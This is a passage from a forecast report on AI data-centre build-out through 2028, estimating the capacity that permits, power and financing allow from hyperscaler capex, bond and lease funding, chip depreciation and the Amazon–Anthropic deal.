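The power supply will probably not support that many sites. The estimate for power and construction included only about 35 GW of new US capacity in 2028, so much of the 62 GW would be late even if every site had its permits. If permits delay the same share of the 35 GW, the estimate for power and construction would fall from 55 GW to about 50 GW. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about power. Its *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that 50 GW will open worldwide in 2027 alone. If that is right, power will allow more than 55 GW in 2028, and a long freeze in Texas would then delay more capacity.

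Over a longer period, permits mostly change where companies build. Developers have far more early-stage sites than they can use, and states such as Mississippi still want data centers. But a replacement site needs a grid connection or power plant, which takes years, so a developer that loses a permit in 2027 will seldom have a replacement running by the end of 2028. These delays reduce the world's running capacity in 2028, but developers should recover most of the loss by about 2030.

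The best estimate is that permits will allow 70 GW of chips in 2028, with a range of 60 to 75 GW.

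## Who pays, and whether the money will last

Power and construction would allow about 55 GW of new chips in 2028. Buying those chips and building their data centres would cost roughly $2.4 trillion, twice what companies spent on AI data centres in 2026. The largest buyers used to pay for their chips with cash from their businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent more than this cash, so further growth increasingly depends on lenders and shareholders.

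### What a gigawatt costs

A gigawatt of data centre filled with Nvidia's newest chips costs about $50 billion, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, SemiAnalysis, 2026). The server maker Foxconn puts the cost of a gigawatt of Rubin chips at up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Of that, $32 billion buys 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each, and $15 billion covers the rest of the data centre.

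The research firm Bernstein published a more detailed split for the earlier Blackwell servers, which *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* summarises. Applying its shares to $50 billion gives:

| Part | Share of the cost | Cost per gigawatt ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs, including their HBM | 39% | 19.5 |
| Network equipment | About 8% | 4 |
| Other server parts and storage | About 20% | 10 |
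| Generators, transformers and backup power supplies | 15% | 7.5 |
| Cooling | 4% | 2 |
| Building, wiring and other work | About 14% | 7 |

The networking figure is a rough estimate based on Nvidia's accounts, in which network equipment brings in about a fifth as much revenue as chips and servers. A site that generates all its own electricity costs a few billion dollars more.

Companies that design their own chips pay less. Amazon's New Carlisle campus cost about $32 billion per gigawatt. If two thirds of new capacity uses Nvidia chips at $50 billion per gigawatt and the rest costs as much as New Carlisle, the average is $44 billion per gigawatt.

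The average cost per gigawatt was lower in 2026, when most new Nvidia chips were Blackwells. Bernstein estimated that TSMC and other chip factories receive $1.1 billion per gigawatt, or 2.5 to 3 per cent of the cost. That implies a gigawatt of Blackwells cost about $40 billion. The world average would then have been about $37 billion, and the 33 GW of chips sold in 2026 would have cost $1.2 trillion, including their data centres. Expensive memory probably explains part of the increase since then.

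At $44 billion per gigawatt, the bills for the next two years depend heavily on how fast sales grow:

| Yearly growth in computing power sold | Chips sold in 2027 (GW) | Cost ($ trillion) | Chips sold in 2028 (GW) | Cost ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 38 | 1.7 | 44 | 1.9 |
| 2 times | 51 | 2.2 | 78 | 3.4 |
| 2.5 times | 64 | 2.8 | 120 | 5.3 |

These bills would be 14 per cent higher if every gigawatt cost $50 billion, and 27 per cent lower if every company could build as cheaply as Amazon did at New Carlisle.

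### How much the hyperscalers spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $250 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2024. At the 70 per cent a year that Epoch AI found, they would have spent about $425 billion in 2025. For 2026 they plan $720 billion to $740 billion, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, and the total has risen since January:

| Company | Plan for 2026, given in January ($ billion) | July | October |
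|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | About 140 | 175 | 170 |

Microsoft's cut in October was due to delays rather than caution. Other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity to it, so it could not spend the money in time.

None of the four had given a figure for 2027 by the end of October, but managers said spending would "accelerate", "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald expects about $1 trillion, which would be growth of 37 per cent, about half the recent rate. However, early forecasts have been much too low before. In January 2026 Wall Street analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capex that year, and by July they expected $730 billion, according to The Next Web (2026).

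The companies' cash income has not kept pace with their capex. Epoch AI found that operating cash flow, the cash a business brings in before investment, had grown by only 23 per cent a year since 2023 at the four companies and Oracle together. On that trend, capex would overtake operating cash flow in early 2027 at Google's parent, Alphabet, and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta.

In the twelve months to September 2026, the four hyperscalers spent roughly $640 billion on capital expenditure, about nine tenths of their operating cash. That left them $62 billion, compared with $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Google spent $9.1 billion more than its operations brought in, partly because of a European fine and a stock of TPU systems for sale.

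All of them are still profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over several years. But they have little cash left for faster growth. The Next Web reports that analysts expected the five companies' capex to rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, and their cash by only about $340 billion. The $194 billion difference is nearly as much as the four largest had left over in the year to September 2025.

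### Where the rest comes from

Bonds are the largest new source of money. The Bank of England estimates that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 per cent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Alphabet has also raised $85 billion by selling shares, The Decoder reports.

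A company can expand without borrowing in its own name by agreeing to lease a data centre that someone else builds. The lease doesn't appear as debt on the company's balance sheet until it begins. The bond investor PIMCO counted $822 billion of such future leases in hyperscalers' accounts, up from $675 billion at the end of February.

Many of these sites belong to special-purpose companies, which exist only to own one project and borrow against it. Meta owns 20 per cent of two such projects, in Louisiana and Texas, which together are expected to cost $41 billion. It will therefore put in about $8 billion, and outside investors will provide the other $33 billion. Meta starts paying rent in 2028 and 2029, and the investors depend on that rent to recover their money. The lenders are often private credit funds, which lend money from insurers and pension funds without going through a bank or the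 bond market.

Smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave have no large profitable business to borrow against, so they borrow against their chips and their customers' contracts. If a company stops paying, the lender can take the chips, so their resale value is important.

Chipmakers also finance their own customers. SpaceX wants to build 6 to 8 GW or more in 2027, which would cost $300 billion or more. Ontiveros and colleagues think it can do so partly because they expect Nvidia to let it pay for chips later. A chip sells for several times what it costs to make, so Nvidia would risk less than the amount it is owed. But sales that Nvidia finances are weaker evidence of demand than sales for cash.

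### One deal, from lender to chip

Money moves partly in a circle under Amazon and Anthropic's April 2026 agreement. Amazon buys $5 billion of Anthropic shares immediately and up to $20 billion more tied to milestones, on top of the $8 billion it had already invested. In return, Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years and gets up to 5 GW of Trainium capacity, according to inter.capital. Amazon uses its own cash and money borrowed from bond investors to order Trainium chips and build data centres for them. It must repay those investors whatever happens to Anthropic.

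Cape Fear Advisors reports that Amazon also offers Anthropic a loan that becomes available as Amazon delivers the computing. The offer ends thirty months after Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026, so it should run until spring 2029.

Even if Anthropic spent all $33 billion of Amazon's investments on Amazon's cloud, that would cover only a third of what it has promised to spend there. The rest has to come from customers and other investors, so the deal is much less circular than it first appears.

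The size of the project is a larger risk for Amazon. At New Carlisle's cost per gigawatt, 5 GW would cost about $160 billion to build. Anthropic's minimum of $10 billion a year covers the rent on roughly one gigawatt. To earn back its money on all five, Amazon needs Anthropic to spend several times what it promised, or other customers to rent the remaining capacity. If Anthropic failed, Amazon would lose its largest tenant and the value of its Anthropic shares, but it would keep the chips. Amazon's bondholders would lose money only if Amazon itself ran into financial trouble.

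### How much the chips have to earn

The rent that an owner needs depends on what the equipment cost, how long it lasts and what return investors require. For equipment that lasts *n* years and a yearly return of *r*, the payment that recovers the cost is:

yearly payment = cost × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)⁻ⁿ)

In a one-gigawatt data centre that costs $50 billion, the servers and network account for about $34 billion. If they last five years and investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, the yearly payment is $9 billion. The building and power equipment cost the other $16 billion and last much longer. Epoch AI uses a yearly payment of 13 per cent of their cost, or about $2 billion. Electricity, staff, repairs and taxes add perhaps $1.5 billion a year.

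| Years the chips last | Yearly rent needed per gigawatt ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 23 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 5 | 13 |
| 7 | 11 |

Epoch AI finds a similar pattern for the cheaper Blackwell servers. Its model gives $8.5 billion a year in the standard case, $13 billion if the chips last three years and $7 billion if they last seven. Interest rates matter less than chip life. Raising the required return from 10 to 12 per cent adds about 6 per cent to the rent, while shortening the chips' life from five years to three adds more than a third.

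Ontiveros and colleagues estimate the market rent at about $12 billion per gigawatt, based on $3 an hour for each Blackwell GPU. At that rent, an owner earns roughly its 10 per cent return if the chips last five years, and loses money if they last three.

An AI company's sales have to cover staff and other costs as well as rent for computing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and spent nearly $10 billion of it on computing. At that ratio, a company that rents a gigawatt for $12 billion needs about $20 billion of sales.

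SemiAnalysis's estimate of more than $100 billion a year per gigawatt is far more optimistic. It simulated how much text OpenAI's and Anthropic's models could produce on Blackwell chips and multiplied that by the prices the companies charge. The two companies' actual revenue is much lower, at about $12 billion per gigawatt across both if each has 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026, as Patel expected. Their chips are sometimes idle, and they also have to train new models, run experiments and serve people who don't pay.

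If companies bought 45 GW of chips in 2027 and 55 GW in 2028, the world's AI chips would need about 160 GW of power. Google and Meta can pay for many of their chips from advertising, which already uses AI to choose what people see. If AI companies rented half of the total and needed $20 billion of annual sales for each gigawatt, their combined sales would have to reach $1.6 trillion a year, or $800 billion if they rented only a quarter.

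Late in 2026, the two largest AI labs, Anthropic and OpenAI, had combined annualised revenue of about $131 billion. Anthropic's was $81 billion, according to *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026). OpenAI's was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier and a fifth below its plan, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Their combined revenue would have to grow 2.5-fold a year to reach $800 billion in two years, or 3.5-fold a year to reach $1.6 trillion.

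Anthropic has grown faster than that. Its third-quarter revenue was twelve times that of a year earlier. But its quarterly growth fell from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third, and the company warned that growth may slow further. At 47 per cent a quarter, revenue would still more than quadruple in a year. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that OpenAI grew about 50 per cent between the second and third quarters before it stalled. The revenue is therefore possible, but only if Anthropic keeps most of its pace or other companies start to grow as fast.

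The cloud companies expect strong but slower growth. Amazon thinks its cloud business can grow by more than 40 per cent in both 2027 and 2028 and reach $1 trillion of revenue in five to ten years. Microsoft's cloud has been growing at about 42 per cent. Much of the cloud companies' revenue is rent that AI companies pay, so adding the two groups' revenue together would count that money twice.

### How long a chip keeps its value

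The investor Michael Burry, who bet against American mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, argues that AI chips are worth using for three years or less. Google spreads the cost of its servers over six years in its accounts. If the four hyperscalers put 65 per cent of their 2026 capex into servers and network equipment, as Google does, they will spend about $475 billion on them. Spreading that cost over six years would reduce their profits by $79 billion a year, while spreading it over three would reduce them by $158 billion a year.

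Patel described the reasoning behind the shorter life, although he disagrees with it. Each new generation offers more performance per dollar, so older chips have to rent for less to compete. An H100 that rented for $2 an hour in 2024 would rent for $1 in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. If it rented for $1.50 in 2025 and $0.50 in 2028, the five-year average would be $1.14, less than the $1.40 an hour the chip costs to own and run.

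He replies that customers can't get enough new chips, so what they pay for an old one depends on the revenue it can bring in. That revenue has increased because newer models do more valuable work and often need less computing for each word. An H100 can produce more and better text with GPT-5.4 than it could with GPT-4. By early 2026, some AI companies were paying $2.40 an hour for an H100, more than twice what the argument that chips have a short life predicts.

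Later prices are consistent with this, although they cover newer or mixed chips. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for more than 220,000 GPUs drawing over 300 MW, according to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026). If the contract covered only those GPUs, the price would be close to $8 an hour for each GPU, and about four times the usual rent per gigawatt. The contract also gives access to part of a second site, so the true price is probably lower. In November Anthropic still said computing under short-term contracts cost "significantly more" than computing it had ordered years ahead.

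Burry has so far been wrong about chips bought in 2023 and 2024. But rents are high because chips are scarce, and buyers of chips in 2028 will need good rents until about 2033. If supply catches up with demand before then, rents could fall as he expects.

Rapid loss of value is a particular problem for lenders who rely on chips as security. If a lender advances 80 per cent of a chip's price and the borrower repays it evenly over four years, the debt after two years is 40 per cent of the original price. A chip that loses its value evenly over five years would still be worth 60 per cent, enough to cover the debt, but one that loses it over three years would be worth only 33 per cent. Chips would lose value fastest in a slump, when borrowers would also be most likely to stop paying.

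A fall in the value of AI chips would not shrink the world's stock much. Electricity for an H100 costs about 10 cents an hour, so the chip is worth running even at a small fraction of today's rental price. If its owner went bankrupt, another would buy it cheaply and put it back into use.

### Warning signs in autumn 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (26 November 2026) called the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank was more worried about how losses could spread than about any single loan. If an AI company can't pay the rent it owes a cloud company, the cloud company may miss its own loan payments. Investors who lose money on both may then have to sell other assets, including government bonds.

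The Bank of England put hyperscalers' debts and other commitments at more than $4 trillion. This total covers six companies, including Oracle and SpaceX, and counts leases, purchase agreements and guarantees as well as debt (Faisal, 2026, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*). Google alone has promised $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations. Most of the $4 trillion is therefore money that companies have agreed to spend over many years in return for chips, buildings or electricity.

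Borrowing is also getting more expensive. Government bond yields in several rich countries are near their highest in two decades, mainly because of energy prices and government debts. The Bank thinks borrowing for AI may also be pushing yields up.

Share prices fell too. Companies on the Nasdaq exchange lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week in November and had recovered only part of it by the 26th, Morningstar reports. On 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Nvidia fell 8 per cent and CoreWeave 12 per cent. A Senate hearing with Jensen Huang the day before also contributed to Nvidia's fall. Hyperscalers can largely ignore such falls, because they pay for chips with cash and bonds. A company that has to sell shares to expand must sell 14 per cent more of them after a 12 per cent fall to raise the same amount.

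OpenAI has the most to lose. It expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, and it was struggling to raise another $20 billion even after lowering its target and its valuation. It still has $130 billion, enough for almost three years at that rate, but it plans to buy far more computing. Investors had not turned against AI companies in general. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed in November, and in early December its shares were 45 per cent above their first price.

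### Contracts and unmet demand

Companies have signed contracts for much of the computing due in 2027 and 2028. In the first seven months of 2026, Microsoft committed to more than 10 GW, worth about $300 billion, mostly for late 2027 and 2028. Anthropic has $895 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing. That total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of estimated payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

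The safety of these contracts depends on whether the customers can pay. Anthropic's commitments equal eleven times its annualised revenue, but they run for about two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to about $45 billion a year, close to what it already spends. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, which is five times OpenAI's current annual revenue. The figures also overlap. For example, Google has promised so much to its own suppliers partly because Anthropic has promised to pay it about $121 billion.

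Short-term purchases are better evidence of demand, because customers could choose not to make them. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, about half of its total, although the high price helped turn a profit of $974 million into an operating loss of $567 million. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) also reported strong cloud growth at both companies in October. At the end of 2026, a shortage of customers was not yet limiting chip sales.

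### What a funding squeeze would stop

Suppose lenders and shareholders became much less willing to pay for AI. Companies would first drop the plans that cost least to abandon:

| Commitment | How soon a company can get out | Effect on the chip stock |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's rental contracts with Anthropic and Google | 90 days | None at first, because the chips can go to another customer |
| Sites where building has not begun | Almost at once, for the loss of deposits | Fewer data centres one to three years later |
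| Chips not yet in production | Depends on the contract | Lower sales after four to six months |
| Sites nearly finished | Seldom worth leaving | Small |
| Long leases and supply agreements | Years, or a large payment | Small before 2029 |

A funding squeeze in mid-2027 would reduce chip sales only from late 2027 or early 2028, because nobody gains much by scrapping half-made wafers. A squeeze that began in autumn 2028 would hardly affect that year's sales.

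Nvidia would also have a strong reason to keep selling, because it can't cancel its wafer orders. Its profit on each chip is large enough that it could cut prices considerably, and companies that still had money could then buy more chips with it. If Nvidia cut GPU prices by a quarter, a gigawatt of computing capacity would cost about 10 per cent less.

The hyperscalers would have that money. Their operating cash flow was about $700 billion in the year to September 2026. If it keeps growing by 23 per cent a year, it will reach about $1.1 trillion in 2028, 50 per cent more than they plan to spend in 2026. They could therefore keep expanding without borrowing if shareholders accepted smaller dividends and buybacks. Part of that cash comes from AI companies, though, so it would grow more slowly if those companies ran short of money. OpenAI, SpaceX, Oracle and the smaller cloud companies would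 have to cut back much sooner.

Even if capex stopped growing, the stock of chips would keep growing, because companies would add far more chips each year than they retired. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $1.2 trillion a year buys about 27 GW, and newer chips provide more computing power per gigawatt. The stock would rise from 53 million H100e at the end of 2026 to about 135 million at the end of 2028. If spending halved in 2027 and stayed at that level, the stock would still reach more than 90 million by then.

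### What money would allow in 2028

The gigawatts that companies can afford depend mostly on how fast the world's AI capex grows from about $1.2 trillion in 2026:

| Growth of capex in 2027 and 2028 | Spending in 2028 ($ trillion) | Chips sold in 2028 (GW) | Stock at the end of 2028 (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 27 | 135 |
| 35% a year | 2.2 | 50 | 185 |
| 70% a year | 3.5 | 79 | 245 |

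Growth of 35 per cent is close to what Fitzgerald expects from the four hyperscalers in 2027. Continued growth of 70 per cent a year is possible, but the four would have to borrow far more. They would need to spend about $2.1 trillion in 2028, roughly $1 trillion more than their operations are likely to bring in. That gap is more than three times the value of the AI bonds hyperscalers are issuing in 2026.

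More likely, they will spend their $1.1 trillion of operating cash and borrow another $300 billion, as in 2026. If other companies' spending stays in the same proportion to theirs, the world total will be about $2.3 trillion, enough for 52 GW. SpaceX's plans and the habit of underestimating capex are reasons for a slightly higher estimate. A $5 billion change in the cost per gigawatt would change the result by about 6 GW.

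Funding should therefore be enough for about 55 GW of chips in 2028, with a range of 25 to 80 GW. Reaching only the low end would require funding to start tightening by early 2028 and stop nearly all growth in spending. The high end would require investors to provide much more than they ever have.
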